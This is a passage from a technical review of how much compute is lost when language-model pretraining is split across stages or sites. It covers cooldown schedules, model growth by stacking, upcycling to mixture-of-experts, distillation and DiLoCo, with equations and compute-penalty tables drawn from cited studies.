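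Producing a finished model partway through a run takes extra compute. The developer can run a cooldown on a copy of the checkpoint and keep training the original at its high learning rate. If the cooldown is 10% to 20% as long as the run so far, producing a finished model at the halfway point adds 5% to 10% to the compute of the whole run. The developer can instead average the weights of several recent checkpoints, which requires no extra training. Hägele and colleagues reported that this improves the model at any point in a constant-rate run, though a cooldown still gives a better result.

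Ibrahim and colleagues propose a similar schedule for training with no planned end, which they call an infinite schedule. The learning rate settles at a fairly high value and stays there from one dataset to the next, and the developer can lower it at any time to produce a finished model. The researchers report that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, did something close to this in 2024. It took a checkpoint of DeepSeek-V2 from before the rate had come down and trained it on 6 trillion more tokens, 30% of them replayed, to make it better at programming.

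Two newer studies try to make such continuations predictable. Wang, Tissue and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models*, extended the annealing law to a second session on different data:

L = L₀ + A × (S₁ + S₁′)^(−α) − C₁ × S₂ − C₂ × S₂′ + B × [1 − (1 + E × S₁′)^(−β)]

Unmarked areas belong to the first session and marked ones to the second, and the other letters are fitted constants. The last term describes the effect of changing the data. When the data stay the same, it disappears and the forward areas of the two sessions add up, as the estimates above assume. In experiments with models of 106 million to 1.7 billion parameters, the last term did not depend on the length of the first session or the size of the model. If long training made models steadily harder to teach, the term should grow with the length of the first session.

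Wang and colleagues also varied how far the learning rate had fallen before the second session. The less it had fallen, the lower the final loss on the new data, whether or not they raised the rate again. They recommend that developers who publish models also release a version from before the cooldown.

*Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training* (2026) describes a method for choosing the settings of a new session. The method involves training small models on the new data, then fitting the best learning rate and batch size as functions of the loss reached, along with the usual relation between loss and compute. These fits can then place any checkpoint on a scale of compute, whatever its history. This could help a developer who inherits a model without knowing its schedule, but the method tunes the second session and does not measure any disadvantage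 of splitting the training.

### Does earlier training do lasting harm?

Evidence that a trained network can be a bad starting point is clearer outside language modelling. In *Same Accuracy, Twice as Fast*, Verwimp, Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2025) trained a small image classifier, ResNet-18, on 70 of the 100 categories in CIFAR-100, a standard dataset. They then continued training on all 100 categories, keeping the old images. The continued model learned more slowly and ended up less accurate than one trained from scratch on all the data. They cite Ash and Adams (2020), who found a similar deficit even when the new images came from the same source as the old. Researchers call the underlying problem a loss of plasticity, meaning the network has become worse at learning.

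Simple changes removed the deficit. One, called shrink and perturb, multiplies all the old weights by 0.4 and adds a very small amount of random noise before training resumes. Together with changes to the loss function, the choice of images and the schedule, it let Verwimp and colleagues reach the accuracy of training from scratch with up to 2.7 times less computation. But that figure excludes the compute used to train the first model. If the first model made as many passes over its 70 categories as the model trained from scratch made over all 100, it used 70% as much compute, and the two sessions together used about 1.07 times as much as a single run. So even their best result would be close to parity with a single run at equal total compute.

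The deficit seems unlikely to carry over to language models. Gupta and colleagues looked for it by starting the second session from earlier Pythia checkpoints. If long training had reduced plasticity, the earlier checkpoints should have adapted better, but the final checkpoint gave the lowest loss. This was a single experiment at 410 million parameters, and it tested only one change of data. Language models may differ from image classifiers because a language model typically trains on each piece of a huge text collection about once, while an image classifier trains on a small labelled dataset many times.

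A different kind of harm appears when the next step is fine-tuning, a comparatively short training on examples of a particular task or style of response. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. Afterwards it was worse, by up to 3% on a test of following instructions and 2% on science questions, and performed about as well as a checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion.

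To find the cause, Springer and colleagues trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then disturbed the weights by fine-tuning or adding random noise. The same amount of noise did more damage the longer a model had trained. At first the model improved faster than it became fragile, but beyond some number of tokens the added fragility outweighed the improvement. They call this catastrophic overtraining.

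The effect has limited relevance to split training. A single run on the same number of tokens would have the same weakness. OLMo-1B had also been trained on about 3,000 tokens per parameter, 150 times the compute-optimal ratio, and Springer and colleagues did not find the effect in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. The effect would be a disadvantage for a split effort that trained a small model for a very long time because its sites could not hold a larger one. It could also matter if finishing each session made the model more fragile at the start of the next.

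That second possibility has some support. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue that the fall in the learning rate is largely responsible. A low rate lets the weights settle into a sharp minimum, where even small changes raise the loss steeply. They estimated sharpness in checkpoints of five open models by adding noise and measuring how much the predictions changed. Two of the models, SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 billion), held their rate constant for most of training. In both, sharpness stayed flat until the cooldown and then rose quickly. From the same point in training, SmolLM3 also forgot more when fine-tuned. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. Falling rates cannot be the whole explanation, because the small models in the earlier study all finished at a rate of zero, and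 the ones with more training were still more fragile.

Direct tests of the schedule also show that it matters. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, a follow-up to the overtraining study with some of the same authors, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the cooldown of a 60-million-parameter model trained on 192 billion tokens. A cooldown over the last 20% of training gave the lowest loss before fine-tuning, but the shortest one they tried, 5%, gave the best balance between learning programming and retaining earlier abilities. Higher peak learning rates also improved this balance. In the same setting, an optimiser designed to avoid sharp minima cut forgetting by 80%, and its advantage grew with the amount of training.

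Yano and colleagues left out the cooldown entirely. After ordinary pretraining, the loss was 0.071 higher than with the best alternative for their 1-billion-parameter model and 0.127 higher for the 8-billion one. After fine-tuning, however, the models without a cooldown scored 0.3 and 1.1 points higher on average across three tests. Most models are fine-tuned before use, so the higher pretraining loss from skipping the cooldown can overstate the harm to capability. A developer who keeps the learning rate high between sessions may therefore give up little, even if a model has to be deployed before the last session ends.

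## What is lost when successive stages change the data or the model?

Developers often use the break between two stages to switch to better text, enlarge the model, or train a new model on the old one's predictions. Such a change risks losing some of what the model learned in the first stage. It can also save compute, bringing the compute penalty below 1, if the first stage uses less compute than a single run would need to do the same work.

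### Putting the best data last

In a staged curriculum, the mix of training text changes during the run, usually towards higher-quality or more specialised material. Developers call the later part mid-training because it comes between general pretraining and the final training on tasks and instructions. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical case. The model trained on 10 trillion tokens of general text, then again on the best trillion of those tokens, and finally on 865 billion tokens that included long documents. Its average score on more than 50 benchmarks rose and then levelled off during the first stage, rose again in the second, and fell slightly in the third. The developers attributed the fall to the change in data and corrected it by merging four checkpoints.

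*ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a similar plan for training a model for mathematics and web search. The model went through two stages of general pretraining, then about 600 billion tokens of mid-training, during which the maximum text length grew from 16,000 to 64,000 and then 256,000 tokens. Code and mathematics each stayed near 20% of the mix, while replayed pretraining text fell from 13% to 9%.

Training on new text tends to displace some of what a model learned from earlier text, so it makes sense to end with the text that matters most for the model's intended use. But neither model report measures how much this order helps, since neither describes a parallel run that spread the same text evenly. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) does compare models that switched partway to a mix containing code or instructions with control models that continued on C4 web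 text for the same number of tokens. However, the control models were not trained on the specialised text in that stage, so any advantage over them would combine the benefit of having the text with the benefit of having it late.

*The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) compared training on a trillion tokens of openly licensed text with a fixed mix against training on the same number of tokens with three successive mixes, in stages of equal length. The staged run began with only the largest sources, mostly patents. The paper concluded that benchmark results were "relatively robust" to this change, provided that similar amounts of most sources appeared at some point in training. That suggests a penalty near 1, although benchmark scores are too coarse to reveal a small gap.

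Frequent changes can be harmful when the budget is small. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) tested curricula in reinforcement learning, where a pretrained model learns from rewards for correct answers. With the same budget, an even mix of logic problems worked better than three blocks ordered from easy to hard, and three blocks worked better than six. The paper's explanation is that each switch overwrites some earlier learning and uses part of the budget on adapting to the new problems. This is a reason to avoid many short stages, but it applies less to pretraining stages of hundreds of billions of tokens.

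For large models, a single run already changes its data in stages. A split effort that pauses where the single run would have changed its data trains on the same text in the same order, so the change adds no penalty. If developers are right that using high-quality text late in training helps, the staged effort also beats a run of equal compute that keeps the same data mix throughout. Their practice suggests they believe this, but there is little controlled evidence of a gain.

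### Growing a small model into a large one

A large model costs more per token than a small one from the first step, even while it is learning simple patterns that the small one could learn too. Model growth avoids part of this cost. The developer trains a small model for τ of the planned T steps, enlarges it, and trains the large model for the rest. With b tokens per step, the total is

FLOP ≈ 6 × b × [τ × N_small + (T − τ) × N_large]

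A single run of the large model would take 6 × b × T × N_large.

The added weights need starting values. The developer can copy them from existing layers, set them to zero, draw them at random, or learn a formula that generates them from the old weights. *Stacking Your Transformers* (2024) compared all four methods for adding layers and for widening existing ones. Each test started with a 400-million-parameter model trained on 10 billion tokens, grew it to 1.1 billion parameters, and trained the larger model on another 97.5 billion tokens. The total compute equalled that of training the larger model from scratch on 100 billion tokens.

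Stacking, the simplest method, sped up training the most, by 49%. It repeats the whole sequence of layers until the model is several times as deep. Using zero weights or learned formulas to add layers worked nearly as well, but adding random layers slowed training by 26%, and no method of widening the model beat ordinary training. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) describes a more gradual version of stacking, which inserts four layers at a time in the middle of the model and copies the optimiser's state along with the weights.

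Stacking works well even though it disturbs the model's predictions. Each layer adds a correction to the numbers passing through it, so a new layer whose output is zero would leave the predictions unchanged. One reason to avoid starting new layers at zero, given by Bu (2025) in *Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion*, is that zero weights can block the gradients those layers need to learn.

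Stacking also worked on a larger model, with 7 billion parameters. Grown from a model with a quarter of the layers, it needed 194 billion tokens to match the loss of a single run on 300 billion, a compute penalty of about 0.65. Bu writes that such comparisons omit the compute used to train the small model, but a footnote in *Stacking Your Transformers* says that its figures include it. The small model accounts for only about 1% of the total, because training it on 10 billion tokens at a quarter of the size takes as much compute as 2.5 billion tokens at full size.

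The percentage speedup from stacking shrinks in longer runs. In a test with 410 million parameters, it was 53% (about 140 billion tokens saved) when the single run had trained on 400 billion tokens, and 31% (about 165 billion saved) at 700 billion. Stacking therefore seems to save a fairly stable number of tokens, which is a smaller share of a longer run. A fitted curve predicts that the grown model would still be ahead after 8 trillion tokens, but that is more than ten times the length of the experiment. The team also had to stop its runs before their learning-rate schedules had finished, and the gap could be different after a full cooldown.

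### How late can a model grow?

Bu reports a much larger saving in compute from an extreme version of growth, in which the small model has one layer or none. With no layers, it can use only the current token to predict the next. Bu trained such models for 80% of 600,000 steps, then expanded them to 60 layers and 7 billion parameters. The final loss was within 0.2% of that of a full-size model trained for all 600,000 steps, at little more than a fifth of the compute. A full-size model trained for only the last 120,000 steps used nearly the same compute as the grown one but ended with a clearly higher loss, so the early steps on the small model had contributed to the result.

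The result depends on keeping the learning rate high until after the expansion. With a constant rate, a grown 12-layer model needed about 30,000 steps to catch up with its full-size counterpart, whether it grew after 10% or 60% of the run. With a cosine schedule, models that grew after the halfway point did not catch up. Bu compares upper bounds on the two final losses, and obtains the difference

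(Σ_{t≤τ} η_t / Σ_{t≤T} η_t) × [L(w*) − L(W*)] + (‖x_τ − x*‖² − ‖x₀ − x*‖²) / (2 × Σ_{t≤T} η_t)

Here η is the learning rate, and L(w*) and L(W*) are the lowest losses that the small and large models can reach. The vector x holds the weights that growth adds. Its value is x_τ at the expansion, x₀ at the random start of a full-size run, and x* at the ideal. The first part grows with the small model's share of the sum of learning rates. The second part is zero if the new layers start at random and negative if copying gives them a better start.

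The formula correctly favours a constant rate, but it cannot explain why the gap is so small. Bu's schedule spends about 84% of the forward area on the small model, which has no layers and cannot get close to the large model's loss, so the formula, taken literally, would predict a large gap. The support for the claim therefore comes from the experiments.

Those experiments also have a weakness, which is that all the language models trained on OpenWebText, a dataset of roughly 9 billion tokens. At Bu's rate of 16 billion tokens per 30,000 steps, a full run makes about 35 passes over the same text. Later passes teach a model less and less, yet in the single run each takes as much compute as the first. The fivefold reduction in compute could therefore be smaller on text that isn't repeated. *Stacking Your Transformers* also tested growing from a single layer and found it worse than ordinary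 training. Its best starting model had a quarter to half of the final number of layers. The two studies used different learning-rate schedules, among other things, and nobody has yet shown which difference explains the conflicting results.

Both studies also put nearly all their compute into the final stage. The small model used about 1% of the compute in the stacking experiments and roughly 8% to 13% in Bu's largest ones. The results therefore provide little evidence about a training effort that divides its compute more evenly.

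Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested longer first stages in *Beyond Sunk Costs*. They used mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, which replace the feed-forward block in each layer with many parallel blocks called experts. A small component called a router selects a few experts for each token, so the model can store many parameters while compute depends mainly on the active ones, those the token uses.

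Wang and colleagues found that, for well-trained models, placing each copied layer directly after its original worked better than adding a copy of the whole sequence after the last layer. The average size of the weights rises smoothly through the layers of a trained model. Copying the whole sequence puts a copy of the first layer after the last, and the average weight size dropped there by about ten times the usual difference between neighbouring layers. Further training then has to correct this drop. When they added experts instead of layers, they copied the existing experts with about 1% random noise so that the copies could diverge and specialise.

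When Wang and colleagues grew models from 3 to 6 billion total parameters, the measured benefit depended heavily on whether they counted the compute used before growth. With a fixed 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP of further training, a 6-billion-parameter model trained from scratch reached an average accuracy of 38.8%, while one grown from a checkpoint at 88,000 steps reached 49.0%. That comparison leaves out the compute used to train the checkpoint. When they fixed total compute instead, most of the grown models only matched the model trained from scratch or beat it slightly. A model grown after 32,000 steps, when less than half the total compute had been used, reached 48.2%. One grown after 64,000 steps reached 46.1%, which was worse than training from scratch. They advise using at least the same order of magnitude of compute after growth as before it.

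Their largest experiment grew a model from 17 billion to 35 billion and then 70 billion parameters over the course of a trillion tokens. The advertised 10.6% improvement over training from scratch again leaves out the compute used in the first stage. At equal total compute, the grown model beat the original 17-billion-parameter model by about three percentage points. This is evidence that growing the model was better than continuing to train the smaller one, but not that it matched training a 70-billion-parameter model from the start.

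### Turning a dense model into a mixture of experts

Upcycling converts a "dense" model, which uses all its parameters for every token, into an MoE model. The usual method copies the dense model's feed-forward block into every expert, keeps the other weights, and gives the router random weights. Because the experts start out identical, the predictions initially stay the same whichever ones the router picks.

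The drawback of that smooth start is that identical experts struggle to specialise, as *Marco-MoE* (2026) notes. *SPRI* (2026) describes two common remedies: adding noise to some of the copied weights and resetting part of each copy to random values. For designs with smaller experts, *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes splitting the block into pieces and copying those. The router's starting weights then ensure that every token uses one copy of each piece, which preserves the original output.

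Liew, Kato and Takase (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, measured how much an upcycled model gains from its dense stage. They trained dense models with up to 1 billion parameters, converted them, and continued training. For a fixed model size, the final loss followed

L = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ ln D₁) + E

D₁ is the number of tokens before the conversion, D₂ the number after it, and the other letters are fitted constants. Longer dense training gives the MoE model a lower starting loss but slows its later improvement, which the α₃ term represents. Liew and colleagues suggest that the copies from a long-trained model are already close to their best values, so they diverge little. In preliminary tests, adding noise did not help.

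When both stages were counted, training a dense or MoE model from scratch always beat upcycling at equal compute. In one experiment, a dense model with 1 billion parameters trained on 74 billion tokens, and the resulting eight-expert model trained on another 37 billion. The fitted laws, with their published constants, predict that an MoE model trained from scratch would reach the same loss after about 37 billion tokens, so the dense stage contributed practically nothing. Each token takes 1.75 times as much compute in the MoE model as in the dense one, so by this estimate, upcycling used about 2.1 times the compute of training the MoE model from scratch. Given the typical error of the fit, the ratio could be anywhere from about 1.9 to 2.4.

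The penalty is smaller in short runs. Under the same laws, it is about 1.6 with 4 billion tokens in each stage. For a model of this size, Liew and colleagues put the crossover between upcycling and training a new MoE model at the same point. A new MoE model needs more tokens to catch up than the dense stage used if both stages are shorter than this, and fewer if they are longer. The crossover comes earlier for larger models. But this rule is useful to someone who already has a dense model. If the dense stage's compute is counted in full, upcycling is worse than training a new MoE model even below the crossover.

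Developers' reports are consistent with this. Marco-MoE's team found that upcycling an existing dense model sped up the training of a model with 17 billion total parameters over a fairly short run of 100 billion tokens. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) say in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* that they train from scratch because the head start from upcycling fades. They cite an earlier study of OLMoE, an open MoE model, in which the model trained from scratch caught up with the upcycled one after about 500 billion tokens and then moved ahead.

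Upcycling likely loses where stacking gains partly because its first stage saves less compute. In the stacking experiments, each token took about a quarter as much compute before growth as after it. In Liew and colleagues' design, a token takes 57% as much compute in the dense model as in the MoE, and the identical experts then make the second stage harder.

### Learning from an earlier model's predictions

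A later model can also benefit from an earlier one without inheriting its weights. In distillation, a trained "teacher" model processes the training text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The "student" learns to match these probabilities instead of learning only from the token that came next, so it also gets information about which other tokens were plausible. Because only predictions pass between the models, they can differ in size and design.

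Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. Their accounting separates three costs. In round numbers, for a student with N_S parameters that learns from D_S tokens, and a teacher with N_T parameters trained on D_T tokens,

FLOP ≈ 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

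The total compute includes training the student, running the teacher to produce its predictions, and training the teacher. If both models are the same size and train on the same number of tokens, the total is 2.3 times the compute needed to train the student alone.

If the teacher's compute isn't counted, distillation beats ordinary training up to an amount of compute that grows with the student's size. Beyond that, ordinary training matches or overtakes it, because with enough data a model can approach the lowest loss its size allows, while a student remains limited by its teacher. Improving the teacher also makes the student worse past some point, because the teacher becomes too hard to imitate.

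When Busbridge and colleagues counted the teacher's training as part of the compute budget, the best student always had a higher loss than an ordinary model of the same size trained with the whole budget. Distillation makes sense when the teacher has another use, such as serving customers or teaching several students. A split effort that needs only one final model does better to train that model directly.

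The table collects the results for all these changes. Penalties below 1 are savings, and all of them count the earlier stage's compute.

| Change between stages | What carries over | Compute penalty | Largest scale tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data mix (*The Common Pile v0.1*) | All weights | Near 1, judging by benchmarks | 1 trillion tokens |
| Early stacking of layers (*Stacking Your Transformers*) | Copied layers | 0.65 at 7 billion parameters; 0.76 in the longest run | 7 billion parameters |
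| Growth from zero or one layer (Bu) | Token embeddings, output weights and any single layer | About 0.2, on heavily repeated text | 7 billion parameters |
| Growth of a well-trained MoE model (Wang and colleagues) | Copied layers | About 1; higher if growth comes late | 6 billion total parameters at equal total compute |
| Dense model to MoE (Liew and colleagues) | Copied feed-forward blocks and all other weights | About 1.6 to 2.1 in the examples above | 7 billion total parameters |
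| Distillation into one student (Busbridge and colleagues) | Predictions only | Above 1 | 12.6 billion parameters |

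## How close does parallel training at a few sites come to one cluster?

Sites that train in parallel and rarely communicate each develop their own weights, unlike a run split over time, which has only one current set. The developer has to combine the sites' weights into one model without losing much of what each site learned. The best-studied method is DiLoCo. In the most careful comparison so far, with two to eight replicas, its compute penalty was at most about 1.4 for models with more than half a billion parameters, and some of the split runs beat the ordinary single run. Part of that success comes from an improvement to the optimiser that a single run could also use.

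### One round of DiLoCo

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, organise training into rounds. Each of M replicas starts from the shared weights θ and takes H ordinary training steps with AdamW, called inner steps. H is the synchronisation interval. By the end of the round, replica m has reached new weights θₘ, and it reports its displacement, θ − θₘ. The sites average the displacements:

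Δ = (1/M) × Σₘ (θ − θₘ)

Researchers call such a displacement a pseudo-gradient, because the outer optimiser uses it as a gradient. It is the sum of H steps that the replica took from H different positions, so it isn't a real gradient. Charles and colleagues note that it is generally not the gradient of any function, so the case for the method rests more on experiments than on theory.

The outer optimiser then applies the average with Nesterov momentum:

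b ← μ × b + Δ

θ ← θ − η × (μ × b + Δ)

Here b is a running total of pseudo-gradients in which older ones gradually fade, μ sets how slowly they fade, and η is the outer learning rate. Douillard and colleagues used μ = 0.9 and η = 0.7, which moves the shared weights by 1.33 times the average displacement in the first round. If every round produced the same displacement, this multiple would grow to seven. Momentum therefore amplifies directions that recur and largely cancels those that keep reversing.

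Each replica starts the next round from the new shared weights but keeps its own AdamW averages, because exchanging those too tripled the traffic without significantly improving results.

Without momentum (μ = 0) and with η = 1, the new shared weights are the average of the replicas' weights. This method is called local SGD. Charles and colleagues trace it to 1993 and say that researchers have reinvented it several times. In 2017, McMahan and colleagues used it, under the name federated averaging, to train a model on mobile phones while each owner's data stayed on the phone. Reddi and colleagues later replaced the plain average with an outer optimiser. Another group had already tried Nesterov momentum as the outer optimiser, but only with two replicas of a one-layer network that synchronised every 20 steps. DiLoCo used Nesterov momentum in the same way to train transformers, the standard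 design for language models, with AdamW inside each replica and hundreds of steps between exchanges.

Nesterov momentum in the outer optimiser matters a great deal. Douillard and colleagues found that plain averaging and Adam both performed poorly as outer optimisers. *Understanding Stability of Outer Nesterov Momentum on Stochastic Pseudo-Gradients* (2026) treats Nesterov momentum's advantage over both as an established finding.

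### The first results

The 2023 paper reported that eight replicas performed as well as fully synchronous training with 500 times less communication. That result depends on which synchronous run one chooses. Douillard and colleagues started from a model with 150 million parameters that had already trained for 24,000 steps, and trained it for another 64,000 with eight replicas and H = 500. It reached a perplexity of 15.02. (Perplexity is the number e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.)

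A single run can spend the same compute in two ways. With a batch eight times larger and the same number of steps, it reached a perplexity of 15.30. With the original batch and eight times as many steps, it reached 14.72. DiLoCo's loss was about 0.7% lower than the larger-batch run's and 0.7% higher than the longer run's. Interpolating between the ordinary runs with one and eight times the steps gives DiLoCo a compute penalty of roughly 1.5 relative to the longer run. The longer run takes eight times as long as the larger-batch run, so a developer might still prefer the larger batch. Douillard and colleagues acknowledge that DiLoCo uses FLOP and data less efficiently than the longer run.

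In other tests in the paper, grouping the text by topic, so that each replica trained on a different kind, gave about the same final perplexity as distributing it at random (15.02 and 15.08 with eight replicas). The timing of the compute also made little difference. A run with four replicas in the first half and eight in the second did about as well as one with the order reversed, and both did better than runs with less total compute.

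### From 35 million to 10 billion parameters

Charles and colleagues made a more careful comparison. They trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, with one, two, four and eight replicas and H = 30. They split each batch among the replicas, so every run at a given model size processed the same number of tokens and used essentially the same FLOP.

For each method and model size, the study tested learning rates spaced by a factor of √2 and batch sizes spaced by a factor of two, and for DiLoCo also five outer learning rates. The search was widened until the best values no longer lay at the edge of the range. The models with 4 and 10 billion parameters were used to test settings predicted from the smaller ones. The table gives the difference in evaluation loss between DiLoCo and data-parallel training, and negative numbers mean DiLoCo did better.

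| Parameters | Data-parallel loss | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 90 million | 3.167 | −0.1% | +0.5% | +1.5% | +3.1% |
| 180 million | 2.950 | −0.2% | +0.3% | +1.1% | +2.3% |
| 335 million | 2.784 | −0.3% | +0.1% | +0.9% | +2.0% |
| 550 million | 2.653 | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 1.3 billion | 2.460 | −0.4% | +0.2% | +0.5% | +1.3% |
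| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | 2.224 | −0.22% | −0.18% | +0.27% | not run |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.19% | −0.19% | +0.29% | not run |

(The paper prints +0.18% for four replicas at 4 billion parameters, but the losses it reports give +0.27%.)

The gap shrinks steadily as models grow, up to 2.4 billion parameters. Estimated from the slope of neighbouring data-parallel runs, the compute penalty for eight replicas was about 2.1 at 35 million parameters, 1.4 at 550 million and 1.26 at 2.4 billion. Because the penalty also fell, the floor in the loss cannot be the only reason the gap shrinks.

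Charles and colleagues conclude from this trend that DiLoCo scales better than data-parallel training. The larger runs support this for two replicas but not for four. The power laws fitted to the smaller models predict that four replicas would match data-parallel training at around 4 billion parameters and be slightly ahead at 10 billion. In the actual runs, the gap stayed at just under 0.3% from 2.4 to 10 billion parameters, and the penalty rose slightly, from 1.06 to 1.09, because loss falls more slowly at larger sizes. The same fits predict that eight replicas would match data-parallel training at around 10 billion parameters. The study did not test this, and the result for four replicas is a reason to doubt it.

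Imperfect settings could explain the stalled trend. The team predicted DiLoCo's settings for the two largest models both with a separate fit for each number of replicas and with one joint fit for all of them. At 10 billion parameters, the choice of fit changed the single-replica run's loss from 2.103 to 2.086. That difference is equivalent to about 1.27 times the compute, and it is larger than any gap between methods at that size. Data-parallel training had only one set of predicted settings, which could be off by a similar amount. The loss tables also give only one value per setting, so they don't show how much results vary between repeated runs. The 0.19% lead of two replicas at 10 billion parameters is therefore best read as a tie.

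### Why one replica beats the baseline

In the single-replica column, DiLoCo surprisingly had a lower loss than data-parallel training at every model size, even though one replica leaves nothing to average and no communication to save. The only difference is DiLoCo's outer step, which every 30 steps applies momentum to the change in the model's weights over those steps.

Kallusky, Nandavanam and colleagues (2025), in *SNOO*, argue that the outer step accounts for most of DiLoCo's strength. In their tests, DiLoCo could beat AdamW with several replicas but worked best with one. They therefore removed the distributed part and used the outer step as an optimiser for ordinary single runs. To measure its benefit, they fitted loss against compute, L(C) = a × C^(−b) + c, separately for runs with and without the step, then calculated how much compute AdamW would need to reach the same loss. On open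 models with 125 million to 1 billion parameters, AdamW needed 1.4 to 1.69 times as much. On larger models from Meta's own training set-up, trained with up to 10²³ FLOP, they report that it needed 1.5 to 2.5 times as much.

These estimates are probably too high, at least for the open models. At each size, Kallusky and colleagues chose the best of up to 27 combinations of outer settings, but used one learning rate for AdamW throughout. They fitted curves with three free constants to only four model sizes, and they warn that so few points could mislead. For the larger models, they tuned both methods extensively but measured the results on modified benchmarks that outsiders cannot easily check.

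Defazio, Mishchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothing DiLoCo with Primal Averaging for Faster Training of LLMs*, found a much smaller benefit. At 160 million parameters, single-replica DiLoCo needed at most 6.3% fewer training steps than a tuned AdamW baseline. Charles and colleagues' results imply similar savings of about 2% of the compute at 35 million parameters and 8% at 2.4 billion.

Defazio and colleagues also showed that the benefit does not require rounds at all. Their method, Generalized Primal Averaging, updates three sets of weights at every step:

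y = μ_y × x + (1 − μ_y) × z

z ← z − γ × g(y)

x ← μ_x × x + (1 − μ_x) × z

Each training step updates the fast weights z with learning rate γ. The model the developer eventually uses is x, a running average of z. The computer calculates each gradient g at y, a blend of x and z. The constants μ_x and μ_y control the averaging and the blend. In practice, AdamW's update replaces the plain gradient. This method reduced the number of steps by 8.7% at 160 million parameters, 10.1% at 1 billion and 9.6% at 8 billion, all in ordinary single runs.

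A developer with one cluster can therefore use the improved optimiser too, and a fair comparison should include it. The next table gives the compute penalty calculated from the losses that Charles and colleagues report, first against data-parallel training with AdamW and then against DiLoCo with one replica.

| Parameters | 2 replicas vs AdamW | 4 vs AdamW | 8 vs AdamW | 2 replicas vs 1 | 4 vs 1 | 8 vs 1 |
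|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 1.14 | 1.47 | 2.13 | 1.16 | 1.49 | 2.15 |
| 550 million | 1.03 | 1.17 | 1.41 | 1.10 | 1.24 | 1.50 |
| 2.4 billion | 0.97 | 1.06 | 1.26 | 1.06 | 1.15 | 1.37 |
| 10 billion | 0.95 | 1.09 | not run | 1.00 | 1.15 | not run |

Splitting never beats the better single run. With two replicas, the penalty is 1.06 at 2.4 billion parameters and disappears at 10 billion, where the losses match to three decimals. With four replicas, it stays at about 1.15 from 2.4 to 10 billion. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses the same data and equates going from one replica to eight with losing a factor of 1.5 in compute. It doesn't include the calculation, but the figure matches the 550-million-parameter row and is a little high for the 2.4-billion one.

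These penalties do not depend on who is right about the size of the optimiser's benefit. If the outer step helps as much as Kallusky and colleagues claim, split runs benefit too, and the penalty for splitting is still how much worse several replicas do than one. The benefit's size does affect how to read a headline such as "DiLoCo matches data-parallel training", which can be true even if a better-optimised single run would have needed noticeably less compute.

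### How often the replicas synchronise

A longer synchronisation interval (H) gives the replicas more time to drift apart before the sites average them, so it should raise the loss. Charles and colleagues tested H = 1, 5, 10, 30, 100 and 300, choosing a new outer learning rate each time but reusing the inner learning rate and batch size from H = 30. From H = 5 upwards, the loss rose with the interval, and it rose less for larger models. They show this only in graphs, without loss values. The best outer learning rate also increased with the interval, although one might expect a lower rate to work better when the replicas disagree more.

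Synchronising at every step gave the worst result. Defazio and colleagues suggest that this is because H, the number of steps between synchronisations, controls both how far DiLoCo's replicas drift and the timescale of the outer momentum, which works best over a moderate number of steps. In their single-replica tests, where drift cannot occur, performance improved as H increased to 64, but the advantage over AdamW had disappeared by 128.

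Estimates of how much long intervals hurt training vary widely. In the original 150-million-parameter tests, going from H = 50 to H = 1,000 raised perplexity by 2.9%. This is a rise of about 1% in loss, or a penalty of roughly 1.25 under the power law from Charles and colleagues. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports a far steeper rise for a 1.5-billion-parameter model with eight replicas. After 10 billion tokens, perplexity was 18.65 at H = 100, 22.67 at H = 500 and 28.17 at H = 1,000. Compared with H = 100, loss was 7% higher at H = 500 and 14% higher at H = 1,000.

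The length of the run probably explains much of the difference. The original tests started from a partly trained model and continued for 64,000 steps, so even at H = 1,000 the outer optimiser made 64 updates. The 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on only a third of its compute-optimal number of tokens, and long intervals in a short run leave the outer optimiser few updates over which to build momentum. Shortening the run may therefore make a previously harmless interval very damaging.

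The interval between synchronisations can also vary. *AutoLoCo* (2026) describes a method that sets the timing of synchronisation during training. It reached a validation loss of 2.784 after 73 synchronisations, while DiLoCo with a fixed interval reached 2.802 after 100. It also beat a schedule of steadily growing intervals based on Spiridonoff's proposal. Its loss was about 0.6% lower than DiLoCo's, a difference as large as many of the gaps between DiLoCo and data-parallel training, so results with a fixed interval may overstate how much splitting raises the loss.

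### Larger batches and longer training

DiLoCo works best with larger batches than data-parallel training does. For a model with 2.4 billion parameters, Charles and colleagues estimate from their fits that the best total batch is about 1.7 times the best data-parallel batch with one replica, 2.5 times with two and 3.3 times with four. With four replicas, each replica's batch is therefore about 80% as large as the best batch for data-parallel training.

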